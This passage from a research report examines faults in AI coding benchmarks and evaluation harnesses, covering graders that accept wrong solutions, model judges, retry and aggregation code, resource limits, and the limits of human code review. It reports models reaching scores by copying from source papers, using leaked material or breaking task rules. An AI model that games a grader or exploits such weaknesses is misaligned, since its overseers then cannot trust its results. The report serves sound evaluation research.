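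One refuted attempt was for Navidrome, a music server. The task was to keep track of album artwork, and the description specified a new database column. The benchmark's test checks only that a folder scan finds `cover.jpg`. The attempt passed without creating the column, so it had nowhere to store what it found. A reviewer who read only this low-coverage test would not find the fault. Navidrome's existing tests would have exposed the missing column, but the benchmark does not run them.

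In another task, from the book catalogue Open Library, the code must report how many records are in conflict. The test data contains only one conflict, so code that always returns 1 would pass.

TestJack's figures depend on AI judgements, although each refutation comes with a test that anyone can run. Yao and colleagues tried a version that saves work by reusing a test on other attempts at the same task. The full audit refuted only 49.2% of the attempts that this version refuted. They attribute the disagreement mainly to vague task descriptions, which make it unclear whether an attempt is wrong or just different.

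### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In May 2026 the startup Datacurve compared the grading of its new benchmark, DeepSWE, with that of SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark and ran 10 model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each solution worked. By the model's judgments, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE's tests.

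The two SWE-Bench Pro figures add up to roughly the one third of attempts that Datacurve considered misjudged, so they may be shares of all attempts. In that case, both α and β would be higher than the published figures. The many false rejects are consistent with OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, although that is a share of tasks, not attempts.

On DeepSWE, TestJack found false accepts in 19.9% of all attempts, while Datacurve found them in 0.3%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the figures are 15.0% and 8.5%. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted as wrong. Datacurve's judge decided whether a solution worked, while TestJack searched for any requirement that it violated. The audits also used different attempts, and Datacurve has a commercial interest in its own benchmark.

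One DeepSWE attempt mishandles a program that overwrites a list with its own elements in reverse order, a case that competent programmers could also miss. TestJack's results don't show how often people would make such mistakes, because it discards any test that the reference solution fails and the team did not audit other human solutions. In METR's study, maintainers would not have merged many of the patches that SWE-bench Verified's grader had passed, but a maintainer can also reject working code for its style.

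A team has to decide how strict to be before it can measure α. Datacurve's question seems closer to the right one for scores meant to show whether a model can complete ordinary programming work. TestJack's standard suits claims that a model's code meets every stated requirement. People wrote most of the tests in both audits, so applying either result to AI-written graders is an inference.

### Invalid scores that start outside the grader

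A correct grader can still produce a score that does not reflect the ability a benchmark is supposed to measure. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, published in July, sort the causes into five classes:

- The answer is publicly available, so the model can retrieve it without solving the task.
- The model can reach files or other information that the benchmark's makers meant to withhold.
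- The program that generates the tasks follows a predictable pattern.
- Feedback during the run reveals too much about the expected answer.
- The evaluation code gives credit for work that did not earn it.

Only the last of these is mainly a fault in the grading logic. To look for the others, a reviewer has to read the environment's configuration and some transcripts to learn what the model can see and do during the run.

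The team used GPT-5.5 to audit 2,385 transcripts. The audit found invalid scores in 67.0% of the passing attempts on Frontier Science, mostly because models had copied from the source papers, and in 66.7% of the 36 attempts on AutoLab. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%, and five groups of attempts had no invalid scores. The team had preselected suspicious attempts for five of the benchmarks, so the rates for those five are not representative of the full benchmarks. On 53 Frontier Science transcripts that people had also labelled, the detector missed 9 of 38 cases of copying and raised two false alarms.

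A model can get an invalid score without trying to game the grader. In one case, the grader for the WildClawBench benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission. The empty test log in the date-library example would have the same effect. A reviewer reading the code can catch such faults by asking what it does with an empty file, but it is easy to forget to ask when every example in the test suite contains an answer.

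### When the grader is a prompt and a rubric

Code can check whether a total is correct, but it can't easily judge whether a memo is persuasive. For tasks like writing a memo, the grader is often a language model with a prompt and a rubric, a list of criteria for awarding points. A reviewer can check whether the criteria fit the task, how many points each is worth, and whether the model receives a reference answer.

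Reviewers also need to read the code around the judge. When Shi and colleagues gave a model judge a perfect financial memo, the judge scored it 0.5 out of 1. The harness had extracted the memo's text and tables but left out its charts. The judge wrote that it could not verify the charts, yet marked those items correct. After the team added a step that processed the images, the memo scored 0.98. A reviewer could have found this fault in the extraction code but not in the rubric.

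A reviewer can learn much less about how a grader will behave from a prompt than from code. The same team gave its production judge three identical copies of one piece of work and got scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A code grader gave all three the same score. Fiedler used one short prompt for every subject, and its instructions seem clear and reasonable. One judge, Mistral Large, wrongly accepted 36% of Gemma 3's incorrect answers in engineering and 72% in law. A reviewer would have no reason to expect either rate from the prompt's wording.

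Anthropic recommends code graders where possible and model judges where necessary. Code is cheaper and more consistent, but it often rejects valid solutions that its author did not expect. A harness can combine the two, with code checking the numbers and a model assessing the writing, so that the reviewer has to trust less of the grading without being able to check it.

Simple prompts also seem to work well. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to set up model judges on four benchmarks that experts had graded. Using one plain rubric reduced the average grading error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges. More elaborate methods, including one that split the criteria into smaller parts, generally did worse. Anthropic gives partly different advice, suggesting a separate judge for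 each dimension of the work. This is not the same as splitting the criteria, but RAND's result is a reason to test whether the extra structure helps before asking anyone to review it.

Both organisations advise comparing model judges with human experts. The reviewer then grades a sample of attempts and counts disagreements with the judge, instead of reading the grader. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With an observed pass rate of 30%, people would need to label about 200 answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. Fiedler's results suggest that a team comparing several models would need labels for each of them.

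A judge's defect count cannot always be corrected for the defects it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model judge that looked for defects in the work of AI agents handling transactions. It recognised only about 20% of the known defect patterns, and in one batch it reported no defects. The usual correction scales up the number of defects found, so it cannot produce a useful estimate from zero. Someone would have to read a sample of the conversations to find out whether that batch was clean.

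## Reading the score aggregation and run settings

After the grader has judged each attempt, a few lines of code determine how to treat attempts that crashed or timed out, whether a task gets a second try, and which results enter the average. A fault in these lines or in the resource limits can affect every task, unlike a fault in one task's tests.

### One model, four scores

Suppose a harness runs a model on 100 tasks. The model passes 60 and fails 30, and the other 10 attempts crash before the grader can judge them. This invented code handles the crashes:

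```python
def run_task(task, tries=2):
    for _ in range(tries):
        result = attempt(task)
        if result.passed:
            break
    return result

def final_score(results):
    valid = [r for r in results if r.status != "error"]
    return sum(r.passed for r in valid) / len(valid)
```

The programmer wanted to rerun tasks that crashed and leave out any that crashed again. But the loop stops early only when an attempt passes, so it also gives the model a second try at the 30 tasks it failed.

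Suppose 6 of the 10 crashed tasks pass on the second try, 3 fail and 1 crashes again. Of the 30 failed tasks, 6 now pass, 21 fail and 3 crash. The harness keeps only the last result for each task, so those 3 earlier failures become errors. `final_score` drops all 4 errors, and the model ends up with 72 passes out of 96 tasks.

| Rule | Passes | Tasks counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count crashes as failures | 60 | 100 | 60.0% |
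| Drop crashes | 60 | 90 | 66.7% |
| Rerun crashes once, count a second crash as a failure | 66 | 100 | 66.0% |
| Rerun everything that did not pass, drop final crashes | 72 | 96 | 75.0% |

The last rule is a mistake, but any of the other three could be right, depending on why the attempts crashed. If a network fault hit ten tasks at random, 60% is too low, and it is fair to drop or rerun those tasks. If the model's own programs used up the memory, the crashes should count as failures. The code gives both kinds of crash the status "error", so they can't be distinguished by status.

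METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much such a rule can matter. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Some attempts broke the rules of the task. The estimate was 11.3 hours with these attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them dropped, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. Dropping them left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust.

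Laboratories sometimes leave out whole tasks. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure problems. If a model passed 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

### Retries, best-of-several rules and averages

Some benchmarks deliberately allow several attempts at each task. A pass@k score counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts passes. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, Anthropic reported 68.0% for Opus 4.6 with one attempt, 71.7% with two and 74.0% with five. Opus 4.5 scored 65.3% with one and 69.5% with two. A faulty retry loop that gave only Opus 4.5 a second attempt would therefore put it ahead of Opus 4.6.

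Choosing among complete runs has a similar effect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, changing `mean` to `max` in code that aggregates five runs would raise the reported score by about 1.7 points on average.

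A reviewer can't assume `max` is a bug, though. When Anthropic assessed whether Opus 4.6 had dangerous abilities, it considered the scores of all the versions it had tested and often used the highest. That makes sense when underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it, but comparing one model's highest score with a competitor's average would be misleading.

Model settings can also change a ranking. On the tool-use benchmark MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.6 scored 59.5% at maximum effort and 62.7% at the next level down. Opus 4.5 scored 62.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 60.6%, so Opus 4.6 was behind both at maximum effort and ahead of both at the lower level. Anthropic put the lower score in its main table and the higher one in a footnote. For BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web, Anthropic turned off extended reasoning because the model did better without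 it. Both choices are defensible and Anthropic disclosed them, but someone reading only the configuration file would not know that other settings gave different results.

### The BrowseComp correction

On 6 March 2026, a month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected two of the model's BrowseComp scores. The original detection system had missed some correct answers that the model reached in unintended ways, and an improved system found them. The single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%, and the multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

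Both corrections lowered the score by 3 questions, but Anthropic used different rules for each. For the single agent, the new system flagged 3 of the 1,266 questions, and Anthropic marked those answers wrong without rerunning the questions. For the team, it flagged 11. Anthropic blocked the leaked material, reran those questions, and kept the 8 that the team still answered correctly.

If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, the team's score would have been 85.94%, and its lead over the single agent would have been 2.2 points instead of 2.8. Rerunning seems fairer, since a model may answer a question correctly without the leak, but it takes more compute. Treating both scores the same way would also have been fairer. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so the scores for the other setups in its chart may still include unintended solutions.

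These changes are small, and outsiders can work out their effects only because Anthropic published the counts and the rules. A reviewer reading the script would have seen a list of question numbers and an instruction to mark them wrong or rerun them, but nothing to show that the list was incomplete.

### Resource limits and infrastructure noise

Resource limits can have much larger effects. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores did not match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of its tasks were failing because of server errors. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container the memory that the benchmark specified and shut the container down as soon as it used more, so a brief spike could end an attempt that was going well. The leaderboard's system tolerated such spikes.

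Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six resource settings, from the strict limit to no limit. The infrastructure error rate fell from 5.8% at the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than at the strict limit.

Raising the resource limit to as much as three times the specified amount reduced crashes but did not change the score significantly. Most of the attempts that crashed under the strict limit would have failed anyway. The same could be true of the 10 crashed tasks in the earlier example. If all of them would have failed, 60% is the right score, and dropping them inflates it by 6.7 points.

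Above three times, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, because the extra memory let the model use methods that it could not use before. In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model called a Bayesian network, some AI models start by installing a large set of data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need much less memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one model over another, which makes it part of what the benchmark measures.

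The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the settings are documented and matched. It also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, but did not measure this formally.

The Terminal-Bench (2026) team has since released version 2.1, in May, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. In eight of those tasks, at least one valid approach had too few resources to finish reliably. Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code gained 12.1% from all the fixes together, the largest improvement among the combinations tested. For version 4.0, the team set resources by Anthropic's method and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. Leading models now rarely run out of time, although Claude Sonnet 5, which used more than three times as many tokens as Opus 5, still sometimes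 does.

### The study of 57 harnesses

These cases come from organisations that examined their own results closely. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, collecting 19,638 issues from the GitHub pages of 57 open-source harnesses, including bug reports, feature requests and questions from users.

Two researchers independently labelled a random sample of 377 issues and settled their disagreements. They then adjusted a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 until it largely agreed with their labels, and used it on the rest. It classified 16,560 issues as relevant to running evaluations and assigned each one a stage and a root cause. The two researchers had agreed on the root cause in only 78% of cases before discussing them, so the root-cause categories are partly a matter of judgement.

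The largest share of issues, 41.4%, concerned the stage at which a harness loads models, datasets and judges. Zhao and colleagues call this stage specification, though it covers much more than the task specification. The most common root causes were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs, outputs or the program's state (17.2%). Errors in scoring or other calculations caused 8.3% of issues. Of those errors, 43.3% occurred in scoring individual answers and 11.0% in aggregation, so aggregation errors made up about 150, or 0.9%, of the classified issues.

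Issue reports don't show that aggregation code is nearly free of bugs, because people report the problems they notice, and a failed installation is much easier to notice than a slightly wrong average. Zhao and colleagues describe scoring errors as typically silent. In one harness, a bug gave a Llama model nearly perfect scores on a set of summarisation tasks, and a user found it only by comparing the scores with published results. The study also counts issues without weighting them by severity, so a confusing instruction counts as much as a bug that changes every score.

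Few of the harnesses would help a user notice a small error. Almost all (96.5%) can compute averages or similar statistics, but only 22.8% can estimate the uncertainty of a score, and 8.8% can warn users when a score drops between runs. The study did not separate AI-written code from human-written code, so it can't show whether models make more or fewer of these errors than people.

### Short code with reasonable choices

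Aggregation code is short enough for a reviewer to read in full, which is rarely true of the tests for hundreds of tasks. Some faults can also be found just by reading the code. For example, a careful reviewer can check in a minute how the retry loop handles a task that fails and then crashes.

Other faults look like good practice. The suggested scoring code for GraphWalks, a benchmark about finding connections in large networks, gives zero when the list of correct answers is empty, which prevents a division by zero. But Anthropic found that many of the questions had an empty list as the correct answer, so a model that correctly returned nothing scored zero. The company changed the code to give full marks in that case.

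The code behind METR's time horizons contained a fault that was even harder to see. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the program was meant to find the values of h and β that best explained the results. It instead maximised C × (fit to the data) − β², with C set to 10. The second term penalised steep curves, so the fitted curves were too flat. For the strongest models, this moved the point of 50% success towards longer tasks.

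On 3 March 2026, METR raised C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The change reduced the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Statisticians often use such penalties to stop a curve from following random variation too closely, so a reviewer who saw C set to 10 would have had little reason to object. Someone had to refit the curves without the penalty to find out how much it mattered.

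METR found that, even with that mistake fixed, fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' time horizons by up to 35%. Most of the resulting estimates stayed within the published confidence intervals, which are very wide. A reviewer can't determine which curve is correct by reading the code more carefully.

This code is therefore hard to judge, even though it is easy to read. It helps reviewers to ask for the number of passes, failures, crashes, timeouts and reruns, and for the score under each reasonable rule. The choice of rule matters little if the scores are close, but if they are far apart, someone has to choose a rule and explain it, preferably before seeing which one favours the model. Anthropic similarly recommends setting the guaranteed and maximum resource levels so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise.

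None of these sources attributes the faults to AI-written code, so it is an inference that the same faults could occur in harnesses that a model has repaired. But a coding model could easily add a retry to get an unreliable run to finish, and a reviewer might miss its effect on the score, as with the empty-log fix in the date-library example. Terminal-Bench's new version numbers show whether, after a change to the benchmark, users must rerun the attempts, need only regrade them, or can keep the old results. A team could make effects on the score explicit by requiring the same label on every pull request to its harness. This would give the reviewer a specific claim to check.

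## How many defects human code review finds

A reviewer can check everything a pull request's label calls for and still miss the fault. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured how often people miss faults. In controlled studies, careful readers find a little over half of a program's known defects, and individual results vary widely. Nearly all of these studies used ordinary human-written programs, so applying their figures to AI-written harnesses is an inference.

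### Inspections at IBM

Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a much more formal process than today's pull request reviews. A trained moderator leads a team of about four, including the program's designer, its coder and a tester. Each member studies the material alone before the team meets. At the meeting, one member, usually the coder, talks the others through every piece of logic and every branch while they look for errors. The team records each error without discussing how to fix it, and stops after two hours because people find fewer errors after that.

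At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a business program of 4,439 statements, and teams of three to five people inspected its design and code. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found 8 more per thousand, and six months of use revealed no others, so the inspections had found 82% of the known errors. In one systems programming project, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

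Both figures combine design and code inspections, so they overstate what code inspections alone found. They also count only errors that somebody eventually found. If another 10 errors per thousand statements had gone unnoticed at Aetna, the true yield would have been 68%. This is a bigger problem for a harness, where a wrong score may never cause a visible failure, so a team could record a high yield only because nobody had found the errors its reviewers missed.

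Inspections also take a lot of time. For systems code, Fagan gives rates of 125 lines an hour for individual preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, a team of four spends nearly 60 person-hours on every thousand lines, not counting fixes. The Aetna teams worked roughly four times as fast or more. In both settings, the code's author could explain it. When a model has written the harness, someone has to reconstruct that explanation or ask the model for one, and Fagan's figures don't cover either case.

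### Reading compared with testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, largely avoided the problem of undiscovered errors by using programs whose faults they already knew. Some were the original programmers' mistakes and others were planted defects. Thirty-two professionals from NASA and Computer Sciences Corporation each examined three programs of up to 365 lines, using a different method for each:

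- In code reading, they worked out what each part of the program did, combined the parts, and compared the result with the specification.
- In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing its code.
- In structural testing, they chose inputs that would execute every statement, and then compared the output with the specification.

The three programs contained 7, 9 and 12 faults. On average, the professionals found 5.09 faults per program by reading, 4.47 by functional testing and 3.25 by structural testing. Reading was also the fastest method, at 3.33 faults an hour, compared with about 1.8 for each kind of testing. For the 42 advanced students also in the experiment, reading had no clear advantage over functional testing.

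Some professionals found every fault in a program and others found none. Across the three methods, the professionals found about 50% of the faults but believed they had found 75%. Readers' estimates correlated most closely with their actual results (0.79), while functional testers' estimates had no significant correlation with theirs. Readers who had missed a lot therefore tended to give lower estimates, although they may still have been too optimistic. A reviewer's confidence in a harness is some evidence of its quality, but a team should probably discount it.

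Testers who ran the code noticed only about 70% of the faults visible in their own test output.

Several faults in the experiment have close equivalents in a harness. The database program treated a record with the key "ZZZ" as the end of the file and ignored everything after it. Another program reported a list as one item shorter than it was. In score aggregation, the first fault would drop results without warning and the second would divide the total by the wrong number.

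All the faults were in the source code, so the readers could treat the specification as correct. Reviewers of a harness often can't, because a benchmark's task specification may itself be wrong or incomplete, and a model may have written both the specification and the grader.

### How fast people can read

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers review their own work and record the defects they find. Review speed significantly affected the share of defects found, even after accounting for the programmers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, programmers found more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two thirds in design reviews. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at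 No Cost* (2016), which also uses data from Personal Software Process courses, gives a lower figure, 53%, for design reviews.

These programmers knew the code well because they had written it, though they may also have repeated their own misunderstandings when they read it. Someone reviewing a model's code starts without that knowledge, so even 200 lines an hour may be too fast to review an unfamiliar grader, but the study did not test this.

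The common advice to review 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from a vendor study. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises ten months of data from Cisco, where 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 lines per review. They used a review tool made by Smart Bear Software, which also analysed the data. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines when a review covered more than 200 lines. Smart Bear recommended 200 lines as a good limit and 400 as the maximum, at no more than about 500 lines an hour.

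Nobody knew how many defects the Cisco code contained, so the study can't show what share the reviewers caught. Another difficulty, noted by the blogger Conley, is that the reviewers found defects at a roughly constant rate per hour. At 15 defects an hour, about the rate in the study, a reviewer who spends an hour on every change will find 75 defects per thousand lines in a 200-line change and about 19 in an 800-line change, even if their attention never drops. The data support spending more time on larger changes, but they don't establish 400 lines as a threshold.

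The threshold has nevertheless become a rule of thumb, which Duerschmid calls the 400-line rule in *Modern Code Review*. Duerschmid cites studies at companies including Microsoft and Cisco for numerical limits on how much code people can take in, and also reports that, in 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects, 66% to 75% of the defects that reviewers detected were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. That would support the rule only if changes of this size made up a much smaller share of the code than of the detected defects.

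A size limit also does little to help reviewers catch the most dangerous changes to a harness, because these can be very short. The fix that treated an empty test log as a pass was three lines long, and replacing `mean` with `max` changes one word.

In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes explaining the change, and reviewers found almost no defects in this code. The authors may have caught their own errors while writing the notes, or the notes may have discouraged reviewers from looking further. Smart Bear read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because reviewers often disputed the notes and considered effects elsewhere in the code. A model can add fluent notes to every change without rechecking anything, so notes on AI-written code are weaker evidence that the code is sound.

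### What review comments are about

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews, counting anything the review team agreed was a flaw. About 75% of these defects made the code harder to understand or change but did not affect what the software visibly did. A long discussion on a pull request can therefore give a false impression of how many errors the reviewers caught.

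Mäntylä and Lassenius also cite Siy and Votta's earlier study of 130 inspection sessions. Of the findings in those sessions, 18% were faults that would make the system fail, 60% concerned how easy the code was to maintain, and 22% were false alarms.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments. Finding defects was still the main motivation for review, but the reviews were less about defects than expected.

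If a grader's reviewers behaved like those in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study, about a quarter of their comments would concern a fault in what the grader does. The rest could still be useful, since clearer code is easier to check next time. But a harness team can't use the number of comments, or a reviewer's request for changes, as evidence that someone checked the grading logic.

### How reviewers treat test code

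A harness is test code, which reviewers tend to discuss less than the production code that users run. In *When Testing Meets Code Review*, Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018) studied more than 300,000 reviews from three large open-source projects, Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, and interviewed 12 developers. Whether a file contained tests was the least informative of nine characteristics they used to predict defects, so they had no reason to think test files were less prone to defects or needed less review.

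Reviewers still discussed test files less than production files, especially when a change included both. In those changes, they were only about half as likely to discuss a test file, according to slides by Bacchelli (2022), who co-wrote the study. Developers interviewed said that they lacked context about the tests, found it hard to move between tests and the code they covered, and had too little time. File order may also matter. Bacchelli cites a 2017 study in which reviewers started with the first file shown in more than half of their reviews.

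Test code often contains bugs. Spadini and colleagues cite research by Vahabzadeh and others, who found them in about half of the projects they studied. Most of these bugs caused false alarms, but some let real defects through. In a harness, the equivalent of a false alarm is a false reject, which doesn't interrupt anyone, so harness teams may miss even the kind of test bug that is easiest to notice elsewhere.

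Attention to tests has since fallen further in some projects. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the 2018 study on six large GitHub projects, using 68,892 pull requests that had at least one reviewer comment. Reviewers on GitHub wrote fewer comments than those in the original study but divided them more evenly between test and production files. After the projects adopted GitHub Actions, which runs tests and other checks automatically, reviewers shifted their attention sharply towards production code. The median comment density for pull requests involving tests fell to zero.

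People may have read code without commenting on it, the projects differed, and other working habits may have changed at the same time. AI-written code is unlikely to explain most of the shift, because five of the six projects had adopted GitHub Actions by March 2022. More plausibly, reviewers saw the checks pass and assumed the tests were fine. That would be a serious mistake when reviewing a harness. The faulty fix for the empty test log also passed its automatic tests.

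Reviewers can recover some of this attention by reading the tests first. In an experiment reported in *Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, 2019), developers who did this found more defects in the tests and the same proportion of defects in the production code, but they reported fewer maintainability problems in the production code. Most developers still preferred to start with the production code because they considered it more critical.

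Putting grader changes in separate pull requests may not be enough to get them more attention. Sun and colleagues note that reviewers in the 2018 data gave test files about as much attention when they saw them alone as when they saw them alongside production code. Fagan's process went further, with separate inspections for the test plan and the test cases. A laboratory could likewise hold separate inspections for its graders and give reviewers time specifically for them.

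### Checklists, experience and extra readers

Fagan thought that people needed training or prompting to find errors, not just instructions to look for them. Before each meeting, his inspectors studied which types of error had been most common recently and read a checklist of clues. The checklist included whether the code tests the correct condition, such as "on" instead of "off", and whether each counter starts at the right value. Fagan did not measure how many more errors inspectors found because of the checklists.

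A checklist for a harness could cover what the grader does with an empty file, whether it skips a check when a value is missing, and which attempts qualify for a retry. A reviewer using it would have a good chance of catching the faults in the delivery grader and the retry loop. It would help less with a mistake that nobody had seen before, and it is unclear how often models make mistakes that people's checklists don't cover.

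Experience made only a modest difference in Basili and Selby's experiment. The most experienced professionals found 5.00 faults per program, compared with 4.18 for the intermediate group and 3.90 for the junior group. Familiarity with the code could matter more, but the experiment can't show this because nobody tested a program they had written. The complaints about missing context in Spadini and colleagues' interviews suggest it does matter. A senior engineer who has never worked on a benchmark may therefore be a weaker reviewer than a junior colleague who runs it every week.

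A larger review team may not find many more defects. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) report in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* that in their earlier experiment, changing the team's size or the number and order of its sessions had no significant effect on defect detection. Results varied greatly for other reasons, which could have hidden a modest benefit, so a second approval on a pull request to a harness may still help. Two reviewers who each find half of the defects would together find three quarters if their misses were unrelated, but a team should not assume that the second reviewer catches half of what the first missed.

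### Maintainers who turned down merged patches

Experts can also disagree about whether a change is acceptable, as the two reviews of SWE-bench Verified did about 82 of its tasks. METR's study of that benchmark roughly measures this disagreement for individual patches. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches to decide whether they would merge them. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without revealing where any patch came from.

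The maintainers accepted 68% of the 47 human patches, a sample small enough that the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. The rejected patches weren't necessarily defective. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being ready to merge, so many of their objections were probably matters of judgement. They were also working on old versions of the code without their usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can change over time. The figure compares a new decision with an old one made under different conditions, so it doesn't measure how often two reviewers would disagree about the same patch today.

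METR divided the maintainers' acceptance rates for AI-written patches by the 68% baseline, so a model whose patches were accepted for 34% of tasks received an adjusted score of 50%. This adjustment raised the maintainers' scores, but they were still about 24 points lower on average than the scores from the benchmark's tests. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that had passed the tests did not meet the maintainers' standards.

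The maintainers rejected some patches only for style or other aspects of code quality. They rejected others because they judged that the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported problem, so reading the code exposed apparent faults that the tests had missed. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes using the tests and 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions, but cautions that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, so the results may understate what newer models can do in normal use.

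In *Research Update*, a smaller study from 2025, METR reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looking at whether they included good tests, and considered none ready to merge. Four had passed tests written by the projects' own developers, but one of those still lacked core functionality, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a model to write graders, although four patches by an old model are very little evidence.

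Both METR studies examined changes to software libraries, where nobody knew the total number of faults. They can show that readers object to code that passes its tests, but not what share of a model's mistakes those readers catch. Basili and Selby could measure the share of faults their readers caught because they knew the faults in advance. A laboratory could do the same for an AI-written harness by planting defects, such as a skipped check or a retry that should not be allowed, and counting how many its reviewers report.

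## Automation bias toward plausible AI-written code

Planted defects could also show whether people read code less carefully when a model wrote it. Psychologists would expect them to, based on decades of research on automation bias among pilots and other users of automated systems. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants. Experiments on code review support the psychologists' expectation less than one might think, but none of them used an evaluation harness, and most did not give reviewers the competing tasks that make the bias worse.

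### Errors of omission and commission

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task. All the students had instruments that were always right and showed everything they needed, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. The students with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid didn't announce (errors of omission) and followed its advice when the instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

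Approving the three-line fix for the empty test log would be an error of commission if the rest of the harness showed that a crashed test program also leaves an empty log. Overlooking the numbers that the delivery grader never checks would be an error of omission. Errors of omission may be more dangerous in a harness, because a diff shows the code the model wrote but not the checks it left out.

The comparison with flying is inexact because a pilot can check the aid against a separate instrument, whereas someone reviewing an AI-written grader may have only the code, its description and its tests, all written by the same model.

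In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people check automated systems less when other tasks compete for their attention, as they would for an engineer trying to restart a stalled run before a release. Automation bias affected experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

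Expertise may offer little protection against automation bias, because it is partly reasonable to trust code that is usually correct. Suppose 1 in 100 of a coding model's fixes is wrong. Someone who reviews 50 of them has about a 60% chance of seeing no faulty ones, and after such a run will probably read the next fix faster. A more reliable model would strengthen this habit, because reviewers would see faulty fixes even less often.

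### Why faults in AI-written code may be harder to see

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand normally has to understand it first, or the change will fail. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, calls this requirement a control gate. He points out that the gate is missing when someone reviews an AI-written change that has already passed its automatic tests, because the reviewer can approve the change without understanding it. People also tend to overrate their grasp of how things work, and Spinellis cites a study that asked students to explain devices such as sewing machines and photocopiers.

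He adds that human programmers make many kinds of mistakes, such as forgetting a step or misapplying a rule, and that a reviewer who thinks differently will often notice them. A language model, he says, generates whatever text is most likely to come next, so its code looks plausible even when it is wrong.

Parts of this argument apply to any code review. People can approve a colleague's pull request without understanding it, and the professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment overestimated how many faults they had found long before language models existed. The difference is that a colleague who wrote the change by hand first had to understand it well enough to write it.

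Spinellis also thinks junior programmers are at greater risk. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) offers some support for this, because the beginners it studied struggled to understand code from language models. But Parasuraman and Manzey's findings suggest that senior engineers are also at risk.

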